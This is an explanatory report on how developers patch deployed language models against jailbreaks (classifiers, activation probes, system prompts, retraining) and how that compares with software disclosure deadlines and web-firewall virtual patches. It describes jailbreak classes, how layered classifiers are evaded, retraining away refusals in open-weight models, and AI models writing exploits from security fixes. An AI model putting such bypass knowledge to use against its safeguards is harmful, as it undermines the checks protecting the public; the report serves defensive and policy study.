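# Patching deployed AI models against new jailbreaks: when to add a filter and when to retrain

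## What does it mean to patch a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, using billions of numerical weights that its developer set during training. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers run their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Each developer decides which requests its service should refuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Its safeguards include training that teaches the model to refuse these requests and separate programs that check what users send and what the model writes. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past these safeguards. Patching means changing the deployed service so that a known jailbreak always or usually fails.

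No developer can expect to patch a model against every jailbreak. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was offline for more than two weeks of June 2026 after the US government learned of one jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's notice announcing the model's return, says that probably no model can fully resist jailbreaks and predicts more of them, many minor.

### How jailbreaks differ

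Jailbreaks differ most in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak obtains only one specific prohibited behaviour, while a universal jailbreak obtains a wide range of them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes a universal jailbreak as anything that lets a user work with the model as though it had no safeguards. Definitions vary in how wide the range must be. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across questions within one field, in that case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the term for text that unlocks many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields. So the meaning of "testers found no universal jailbreak" depends on how wide a range the testers required.

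A successful jailbreak can also be less useful to the attacker than expected, because the changes that get a prompt past the safeguards tend to make the answers worse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports tests in which some jailbreaks cut accuracy on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, though the loss varied considerably between jailbreaks.

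Attack classes matter more to a defender than single prompts. An attack class is a family of jailbreaks that share one technique, so one fix may cover many variants. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, sort published attacks into five broad kinds by how they work: searching for a prompt by optimisation, using a second model to write it, disguising the request, working through code or tools, and spreading the attack over several turns of conversation. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) criticises developers for mostly fixing the specific mechanism of one attack, leaving models open to many similar attacks.

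### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, to examine some code for weaknesses.

The service first checks the user's account to determine which safeguards the later steps will apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model has the same weights as a second product, Claude Mythos 5.1, and differs only in its safeguards. Vetted individuals and organisations can get Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, while everyone else gets Fable 5.1.

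Next, the service puts a system prompt in front of the programmer's text. It contains standing instructions from the developer or from the business whose application the programmer is using. Given harmful test requests in seven languages, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time with no system prompt and 99.53% with a near-final version of the one for Anthropic's chat site. Refusals of benign requests also rose, from none to 0.34%. The method's weakness, as *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) points out, is that the instructions sit in the same context as the attacker's text.

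Classifiers are smaller AI systems that judge whether an exchange is harmful. In the older design, an input classifier reads the request before the model does, and an output classifier reads the answer before the user does. Anthropic has since merged the two into one classifier that reads the request and answer together, because some jailbreaks look harmless when either is read alone. In Anthropic's tests with human attackers, the merged classifier cut successful attempts by more than half but used 50% more compute. To offset this increase, a probe now screens exchanges first. It is a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model already computes.

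In Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks, the probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a larger classifier. The system uses the results from both to determine whether to block. After a block, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers on most interfaces, so the user usually doesn't get a refusal.

If no classifier intervenes, the programmer depends on the main model. Anthropic has also trained this model to decline dangerous requests, and that training is stored in its weights.

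Last, the service keeps a record of its traffic. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on models of this strength be kept for 30 days, and it checks past traffic with classifiers that would be too slow for a live conversation. For Fable 5.1, it has exempted eligible business customers while it prepares a system that, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Reviewing logs can reveal that a jailbreak is circulating and provide grounds for closing an account, but it can't undo an answer the model has already given.

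| Point in the path | What can change | Who can change it | Rough time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account checks | Who may use the model, and with which safeguards | Developer; a business, for its own users | Same day to cut access off, longer to vet people |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | Developer or business | Hours |
| Input and output classifiers | Rules, thresholds, the classifier itself | Developer; a business can add its own | Hours to build, often 1–10 days to release |
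| Main model | The weights | Developer | Weeks to months |
| Log review | What reviewers search for, how long records last | Developer, sometimes the customer | After the event |

The classifier times come from Anthropic's own trials and plans; most of the other times are estimates. In its 2025 tests, Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier from reported jailbreaks and one to two hours to evaluate it. In some cases, it took days more to reach users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a more careful update, which took several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. Afterwards, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Deciding what the classifier should block seems to take longer than training it. Release dates give a rough idea of how long it takes to update the main model. Fable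 5.1 came out twelve weeks after Fable 5, though Anthropic had plenty of reasons besides safety to release a new version.

A business that builds on somebody else's model has fewer options. *From Models to Services* (2026) assessed 50 defences and found that customers could add 20 of them to an unmodified service, while the other 30 need the provider's involvement. One example of what a business can do by itself is *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models that keeps moderation rules and thresholds in the business's own configuration. The business can revise them without retraining anything.

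### Filter, retrain, or neither

An inference-time mitigation, or filter for short, is a defence around a running model that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Classifiers, probes and system prompts are all filters. A classifier counts even if the developer has just trained it from scratch, because that training doesn't change the main model's weights. Retraining means changing the main model's weights.

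Xin and colleagues write the filtered service as F(M(F(P))), where P is the prompt, M the model and F the filter. A jailbreak succeeds only if F lets both the prompt and the answer through and the answer is harmful. An attack that gets past the first check is more likely to get past the second, at least where the same filter does both, so multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how many attacks get through. In one of their tests, an automated attack on the small open model Mistral-7B, Meta's Llama Guard filter caught 87% of the prompts and 76% of the answers. If the misses were independent, 0.13 × 0.24, or about 3%, would have passed both checks, but 9% did.

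Companies usually add a filter first because it is quick. As Quanta Magazine explains, they can block a forbidden prompt before it reaches the model instead of fully retraining the model. But the model keeps its flaw. Web administrators call this a virtual patch, a firewall rule that blocks attempts to exploit a software flaw without fixing it. Retraining targets the flaw itself and need not add to the cost of each request, but it changes a network that every user relies on for everything else. It can also affect the filter. If the filter is a probe, engineers fitted it to the activations of one particular model, so they will probably need a new one after retraining.

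Other responses leave the jailbreak working. The developer can withdraw the model, which ends both the harm and the legitimate use. It can also restrict access, for instance to people whose identity it has verified, or accept the flaw.

Leaving a jailbreak unpatched makes sense when it gives an attacker nothing new. A draft severity scale from Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. If it scores zero on the first criterion, the scoring ends. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have rated as serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner finds it.

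People disagree about how often a developer has no choice but to accept a jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of the problem. It cites Google's view that such fixes take long-term work across disciplines, but rejects it because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two sides may be talking about different repairs, since a filter against a known class of jailbreaks can be quick to add even when fixing the model's underlying weakness is slow.

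### How a model flaw differs from a software flaw

A software maker that publishes a patch has done half the job, because somebody still has to install it. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes the long tail of old devices that have no team to update them and sometimes no means of taking an update. A hosted model has almost no such tail. The developer changes the copy on its servers, and the next request from any user meets the new version. (Models that other companies' clouds also sell may lag a little.)

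A jailbreak is harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw. An engineer can often find the faulty line of code, correct it and check that the attack no longer works, but a jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned early on that because machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, their flaws are hard to locate and patches are often partial and expensive. According to CNAS, training teaches a model an approximate boundary between what to answer and what to refuse, and better data make that boundary more accurate but never entirely correct. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, reached a similar view of prompt injection, a related attack in which hostile instructions arrive inside material that the model is processing. Because a language model has no built-in distinction between data and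 instructions, there may never be a complete remedy of the kind that exists for older attacks on databases.

A fix for a model works only with some probability, unlike a corrected line of code, which stops the same attack every time. Anthropic said its new Fable 5 classifier blocks the specific technique in the report in over 99% of cases, but attackers can retry. If a fix stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred blocked requests from one account should attract attention, which is a good reason to review logs.

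A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot patch the copies people have downloaded, because it can neither recall nor alter them. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to adopt it, and anyone using the model for attacks will not want to. This differs from ordinary software, where the person running an outdated version is usually the potential victim and so has a motive to update. The security group Blue41 notes that a provider's content filters do not stop people who run open models themselves. These people can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, warned of such uncontrolled variants after a US government evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, was about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Theft would create the same problem for a closed model, and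 Anthropic lists as a threat an attacker who steals the weights and circulates a version without safeguards.

### What a fix costs

Six costs decide which response is best for a given jailbreak.

- Harm before the fix. This grows with the disclosure-to-patch interval, the time from the report or publication of a flaw to the release of a fix. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks of its guarded models to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less.
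- Harm that leaks past the fix. Residual harm is the share of an attack's expected harm that remains afterwards. Tests normally measure something simpler, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts with a given attack that obtain a prohibited answer. In Anthropic's 2025 trial a new classifier cut that rate from 11% to 0.53%, about a twentieth. The harm may fall by less if determined attackers keep trying.
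- False positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or sends to a weaker model. The same classifier raised blocking on a set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A spokesperson for the company told Fortune (2026) that users of Fable 5 might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers against new threats.
- Computing. Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model. The redesign with the probe brought that down to about 1%.
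- Engineering and testing. In the month before Fable 5's launch Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. For Fable 5.1, one outside firm alone spent roughly 74 hours attacking them, with more than 6,500 requests.
- New faults. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful test requests, against 96.94% for Fable 5, so the newer weights were somewhat worse on this measure. With the chat site's system prompt the two models came out almost level, at 99.53% and 99.54%. Users of the chat site would hardly have noticed the regression, while a business that called the model with no system prompt had to rely on the remaining safeguards.

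## How fast do software makers fix reported flaws, and do deadlines help?

Software makers release patches sooner when somebody publishes a flaw or sets a date for publishing it. But publishing a flaw also leads to attacks, so too short a deadline can do more harm than no deadline. Economists and security researchers have studied this trade-off since the early 2000s, and much of their work is relevant to the harm a jailbreak does before developers fix it.

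In this research, a vendor is the company or project that maintains a piece of software, an exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack that software, and disclosure means making a flaw's details public. People who find flaws usually tell the vendor privately and allow it a grace period before disclosure. The most common period is 90 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports on to vendors, allows 45 days by default. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them, allows 120.

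### Vendors patch faster once a flaw is public

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of flaw reports, to measure how long vendors took to release patches. They used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it hasn't already done so. Unlike a plain average of patch times, this method can include flaws that were still unpatched when the data ended.

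Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. The conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that disclosure raised that chance by 137%, to 2.37 times its level without disclosure, and that instant disclosure brought a patch forward by almost 29 days. For example, if a vendor had a constant 2% chance of patching a flaw each day, half of its flaws would still be open after 34 days. Raising the daily chance to 4.74% would shorten that to 14 days.

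Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than makers of closed software. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. The 2006 version suggests this was because CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and they valued its analysis of each flaw. If so, how fast a vendor responds depends on who delivers the report as well as on whether the flaw becomes public.

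These findings are observational. People choose which flaws to publish immediately, so disclosure will look more effective than it is if they tend to choose glaring flaws that are easy to fix, and less effective if they tend to publish when a vendor has ignored them. The journal version repeated the analysis on another public dataset with consistent results, which makes a quirk of one database less likely but doesn't establish causation. The data are also at least twenty years old.

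Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, applied survival analysis to data from US government flaw databases and vendors' websites. Vendors were faster to fix flaws that let an attacker read or alter data than those that let an attacker make a system unavailable. They also responded faster under pressure from legislation, so pressure other than publicity can speed up fixes.

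There is less evidence on whether deadlines help. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, studied deadlines of 45 to 182 days that three research organisations had recently announced. They found strong evidence that the 182-day deadline, which the Zero Day Initiative then used, sped up patch development. They had only indirect evidence on deadlines of 45 and 60 days, which suggested that these might be impractical.

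### Why a grace period can be too long or too short

Without outside pressure, a vendor tends to patch later than would be best for everyone, because it bears the full expense of hurrying but only part of the losses from delay. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a social planner, representing a public-interest body such as CERT/CC, that sets the grace period before a flaw is disclosed, and a vendor that decides when to release the patch. The planner can use the grace period to make delay more expensive for the vendor.

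A simplified example with invented numbers shows why vendors may patch too slowly. Suppose that finishing a patch in T days costs $3.6 million divided by T, so faster work costs more. While the flaw is secret, it does $1,000 of harm a day, and the vendor bears a quarter of that through lost sales and reputation. The total cost to society is 3,600,000/T + 1,000T, which is lowest at 60 days. The vendor's own cost is 3,600,000/T + 250T, which is lowest at 120 days, so the vendor takes twice as long as is best for society.

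Now suppose that disclosure raises the harm to $5,000 a day, because more attackers know about the flaw.

| Grace period | Vendor releases patch | Cost of making the patch | Harm to users | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | Day 54 | $67,000 | $148,000 | $215,000 |

With a 60-day grace period, the vendor finishes the patch on day 60, because each day of delay after disclosure would cost it $1,250 in harm and save it less than $1,000 in engineering. With a 30-day period, meeting the deadline would cost the vendor more than missing it, so it releases the patch on day 54. For the 24 days in between, users face attackers who have read the details of the flaw, and the total cost is higher than with no deadline.

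The deadline works only because disclosure would hurt the vendor. In this example, the vendor will patch by day 60 only if publication would multiply the daily harm by at least four. If attackers already know about the flaw, publishing it does little beyond embarrassing the vendor, so the threat of publication is much weaker.

The numbers don't measure the quality of the patch, which Arora, Telang and Xu also treat as depending on the grace period. A rushed patch may fail or break something else. The numbers also don't account for what users can do to protect themselves. Someone who learns of a flaw can switch off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the machine, which is the main argument for publishing before a patch exists. Cavusoglu and colleagues, who modelled the same problem, concluded that the best policy depends on the flaw, users' costs and the vendor's incentives, so no fixed number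 of days can suit every case.

The 29 days that instant disclosure saved can be weighed in the same way. Suppose a vendor would patch a flaw in 60 days if it were secret and in 31 days if it were public. Instant disclosure then reduces total harm only if it multiplies the daily harm by less than 60/31, or about 1.9. For a patch that would otherwise take 90 days, the limit is about 1.5. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, an earlier working paper by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), found that disclosure makes attacks more frequent, though their frequency falls over time. The value of the extra speed depends on the size of that increase, which AI has probably made larger.

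### Organisations that install patches may not hurry

A vendor's patch protects users only once they install it, and publicity seems to affect users differently from vendors. The security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, organisations took longer to deal with a flaw when the exploit code had come out before the patch, even when the time was counted from the patch's release. The early code gave attackers an average head start of 47 days.

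This finding and that of Arora and colleagues can both be true, because they measured how fast vendors write patches, while Kenna and Cyentia measured how fast organisations apply them. A vendor facing public exploit code may hurry out a patch that its customers then take a long time to install. In about nine of the 15 months the analysis covered, attackers were exploiting flaws at a higher rate than defenders were patching them.

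The analysis includes only flaws that somebody exploited, so it can't show how often publication leads to no attack. Published exploit code also helps antivirus companies recognise attacks, so some of the apparent rise in exploitation may be a rise in detection. Attacks were also less widespread than the headline figures suggest. Among the flaws with early exploit code, only 6% of the exploits were found at more than 1% of organisations. Still, exploit code came out before the patch for about a third of the flaws.

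### A patch tells attackers where the flaw was

Even if a flaw is kept secret until the patch is ready, attackers can then learn about it by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang reported in 2006 that attacks spiked after a vendor patched an unpublished flaw, then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks.

For years, working out an exploit from a patch required scarce expertise, which gave users time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) lists some earlier examples of the delay. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

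Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how fast language models could turn security fixes into working exploits. They gave each model 18 fixes from the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, along with the component's name and a severity rating. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, produced a first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, typically took 19 days to release such a fix to users after adding it to its public code.

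They ran a similar test on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, where the models had to work from compiled programs because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview turned eight of the flaws into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11.

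The Windows test also casts doubt on how vendors rank flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview was able to crash the machine using 13 of those 14. The ratings are based on human attackers, and a severity scale for jailbreaks could go out of date in the same way if it scores how easily someone can turn an answer into an attack.

These times may differ from those of real attacks. Anthropic had switched off its safeguards, and the models were told which code changes fixed security flaws. The Firefox test also ran the JavaScript engine alone, whereas the browser runs web content in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what hostile code can reach. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that compromising the whole browser takes a chain of exploits, including one that escapes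 the sandbox.

The research group Epoch AI removed several of these advantages. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking or downloading anything. It could use only information available on the day each Firefox version came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, and that the model picked out the relevant ones by itself.

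GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12. No provider's safeguards intervened, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure is what an attacker pays once everything is set up. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 for each version. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed, but the researchers don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since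 better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

Vendors have started to shorten the gap. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, though an attacker who needs two days can still use most of that week. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship. Xiao and colleagues prefer to reduce the number of flaws, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors, which would leave attackers fewer patches to study.

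Restricting the strongest AI models to defenders gives them a short head start. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM 5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Can repairs keep up with the flaws that AI finds?

AI has also increased the number of flaws that need a patch. In the most encouraging case, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to search Firefox for flaws and fixed 271 of them in a single release, Firefox 150. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively (quoted in Willison, 2026).

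Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers lose an advantage when finding flaws takes less work. An attacker can spend months looking for one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. Mozilla had also not seen the model find any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it doubts that future models will discover entirely new kinds.

The argument depends on having people to make the repairs. Mozilla has a large and experienced security team, and Holley said that others might need to put everything else aside to do the same. Many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, and even false reports take up their time. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Mozilla's engineers recall that AI-written reports used to be easy to produce but took a lot of time and effort to answer. The reports have since become much better, but someone still has to write,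 test and release a fix for each correct one.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October" by autumn 2026. He expects the steep rise in recorded flaws to take a long time to level off. He takes the reported strain on incident responders as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs.

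Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws it reports from January 2027. Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch is released, if that is sooner. The target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven more for a flaw under attack. After a patch is released, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it.

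McQueen and colleagues already doubted in 2011 that 45 days was practical, and 30 days is shorter still. Under the simplified model, both periods may be reasonable now. If other people's AI tools are likely to find the same flaw, it does more harm while it is still officially secret, so the best time to patch is earlier. In the worked example, raising that harm from $1,000 to $4,000 a day cuts the best time from 60 days to 30. AI can also make patches cheaper to write, and Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its reports where it can.

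When a maintainer has hundreds of reports, hurrying one patch delays the others. Anthropic's policy is therefore to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Limiting the flow of reports may help such a project as much as extending any single deadline.

### What carries over to a hosted model

When a developer releases a fix for a hosted model, the release also installs it, so there is almost no equivalent of the people in the Kenna and Cyentia analysis who were slow to install fixes. Attackers don't get a new program to compare with the old one. They can find out that a technique has stopped working, and they may learn roughly what a filter blocks by testing variants, but they can't read the change.

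If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, the first company to fix it could point attackers towards the others by announcing the fix. When a software flaw affects many projects, Anthropic's policy is to give every maintainer the information they need before going public. AI developers could do the same for shared jailbreaks.

There is still a delay between a report and a fix, and a model developer may have less reason to shorten it than a software vendor. A software flaw usually harms the vendor's own customers, while a jailbreak often harms outsiders, such as the target of a cyberattack, and the customers put up with the false positives that a fix creates. In the worked example, reducing the vendor's share of the harm from a quarter to a sixteenth lengthens the delay from 120 days to 240. Bad publicity and government pressure give developers a reason to act faster, and Temizkan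 and colleagues' result on legislation suggests that such pressure can work.

There is also less reason to publish a working jailbreak than a software flaw, because the outsiders it threatens don't run the model and can't switch anything off. A business that builds on the model could add its own filter, but that would protect only its own service, and an attacker could use the model through another one.

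Grace periods for software were designed around the time it takes to write and test a patch. A filter can be ready in days, so a 90-day deadline would be much longer than needed, but a seven-day deadline would be too short for retraining. Anthropic's seven-day target for software flaws under attack can be met with either "a patch or mitigation", so a vendor can use a temporary defence. A deadline of a few days for fixing a jailbreak would in practice require a filter, and would give the developer no further reason to retrain once the filter was running.

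## What have temporary patches in web firewalls gained and cost?

Website owners have long had to choose between a quick filter and a proper repair. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Best Practices*, which grew out of a 2011 meeting, credits makers of network security systems with coining the term "virtual patch" some years earlier. Since then, virtual patches have sometimes protected sites before attackers knew of a flaw. But attackers bypass many of them, and the firewalls that run them can fail.

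### How a virtual patch works

A web application firewall is a program that sits between a website and its visitors. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The firewall parses each request, splitting it into fields such as the address, headers, cookies and body, and then checks the fields against its rules. Each rule names a field, a pattern to look for and an action to take if the pattern is there, such as blocking the request, recording it or making the visitor solve a puzzle. If no rule matches, the request goes through to the site. Many vendors build their rules on the Core Rule Set, a free collection from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security.

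A virtual patch is a firewall rule added for one known flaw. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* recommends it when developers are busy, or when the owner can't change the code because another company wrote it. Suppose a page has a field that should contain only a customer number, but the site passes anything typed there to its database. An allowlist rule allows only valid input, in this case digits. A denylist rule blocks signs of the attack, such as a punctuation mark it needs. Denylist rules are usually quicker to write but easier to evade. OWASP advises against the easiest rule to write, which blocks only the exact text of the reported attack.

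The rule first runs in logging mode, where the firewall records matching requests but lets them through, so the defender can see which ordinary visitors the rule would have blocked. The people who found the flaw then attack again, and if they get past the rule, the defender rewrites it. Once the rule passes both checks, the defender switches it to blocking. OWASP suggests approving virtual patches in advance, as companies do with antivirus updates, and testing them less than software patches because the site's code doesn't change.

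According to OWASP, a 50% reduction in 10 minutes is better than a 100% reduction in 48 hours, but that depends on what happens afterward. The table measures harm in hours of full exposure, assuming that attacks arrive at a steady rate.

| Response | Harm after 2 days | After 4 days | After 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual patch only | 24 | 48 | 360 |
| Repair only, at 48 hours | 48 | 48 | 48 |
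| Virtual patch, then repair at 48 hours | 24 | 24 | 24 |

By the fourth day, the virtual patch alone has let through as much harm as waiting for the repair would have. Using both is best, and OWASP recommends that separate teams work on them at the same time. Even if the owner takes longer to make the repair because the virtual patch is in place, using both lets through less harm than the repair alone, as long as the repair takes less than twice as long as it would have without the patch.

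### The React flaw of December 2025

React is a popular software library for building websites. On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React Server Components, the part that runs on a site's servers. An attacker could run any code on a vulnerable server with one request, without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, was nicknamed React2Shell and got the maximum severity score of 10. The React team had a fix on 1 December and began arranging temporary protection with hosting companies (React, 2025).

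Cloudflare, which runs a firewall in front of many of the world's websites, started blocking the attack with a firewall rule at 17:00 GMT on 2 December, for free and paying customers. React disclosed the flaw and published the fix on 3 December. Cloudflare (2025) had seen no attempt to exploit the flaw before then. That day, Cloudflare changed only the rule's description, to add the flaw's official number (Cloudflare, *WAF Release*, 2025).

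The rule was therefore in place a day before the disclosure, though React's developers had written the fix even earlier. The rule mainly gave site owners time to install the fix. Attack attempts began within hours of disclosure, and *React2Shell* (2025), Davidson's page on the flaw, says a working public exploit was circulating after about 30 hours. Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* reported a Shadowserver Foundation count of more than 644,000 domains that still had vulnerable code on 8 December. Some of those sites were behind firewalls or had other protection from their hosts.

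Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports 582 million matches for its React rules between 3 and 11 December. Many came from security teams scanning for vulnerable sites, so the total is not a count of attacks. Sites without such protection fared worse. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that attackers had hit more than 60 organisations by mid-December.

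On 5 December, part of Cloudflare's network failed while the company was extending this protection. The firewall copies the body of each request into a 128 KB memory buffer for inspection. Next.js, a framework built on React, accepts requests of up to 1 MB by default, so Cloudflare began gradually rolling out a 1 MB buffer. Engineers then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, and they switched it off because customers' traffic didn't depend on it.

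They did this through a configuration system that updates every server within seconds. On Cloudflare's older proxy software, the change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The software correctly skipped the test rules but then tried to read their results, which didn't exist, so visitors got an error instead of the website. The rule that blocked React attacks did not cause these errors, and the larger buffer contributed only by prompting the engineers to switch off the tool.

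Cloudflare (2025) reported that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the HTTP traffic it serves. The affected customers used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. TechInformed lists the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai among the services that went down.

Cloudflare lost 28% of its requests for 25 minutes. If traffic was steady, that is equivalent to a total outage of seven minutes, or about one request in 75,000 over a year. A slightly overbroad rule could easily block more legitimate requests than that, but it would block them a few at a time, whereas the outage cut off whole businesses at once.

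The outage exposes a weakness in OWASP's case for lighter testing. A virtual patch doesn't change the website's code, but engineers may have to change the firewall to support it, and thousands of sites can depend on the same firewall. Cloudflare responded by introducing gradual rollouts and quick reversal for configuration changes too. It also planned to make more of its systems "fail open", meaning they let traffic through unchecked after an error instead of dropping it.

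### How well the rules hold

Vercel, which maintains Next.js and hosts sites built with it, paid outsiders to attack its firewall. It offered $50,000 for each verified technique that got a React2Shell attack past the rules. CyberScoop reports that 116 researchers took part and that Vercel paid $1 million for 20 techniques. One of Davidson's collaborators, writing on her blog, sylvie.fyi, counts 23 techniques. One team, Hacktron, earned $170,000.

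Twenty holes is a lot, given that Vercel had prepared its defences before the disclosure. But it closed them quickly, with 20 updates in 48 hours, according to Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025). We don't know how many of the holes criminals would have found without a reward, but they were trying. By January 2026 the security firm GreyNoise had recorded more than 70,000 different versions of the attack, which Decipher's *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (2026) describes as an effort to get past existing defences.

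Vercel also had a second defence on the machines that run its customers' code. Data from it gave the company "high confidence" that the firewall had stopped nearly all real attacks. Vercel sells the firewall, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its method is good because a separate defence behind the firewall can detect attacks that the firewall missed, which the firewall's own logs don't record.

Attackers can adapt quickly, as they did with Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j. Graham-Cumming and Martinho report in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* that the first attempt to exploit it came nine minutes after its disclosure on 9 December. For the first couple of days, most attackers used the plain form of the attack, which simple rules stopped. Then disguised forms became common. Cloudflare's firewall blocked an average of 5,483 requests a minute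 on 10 December and 27,439 on 12 December.

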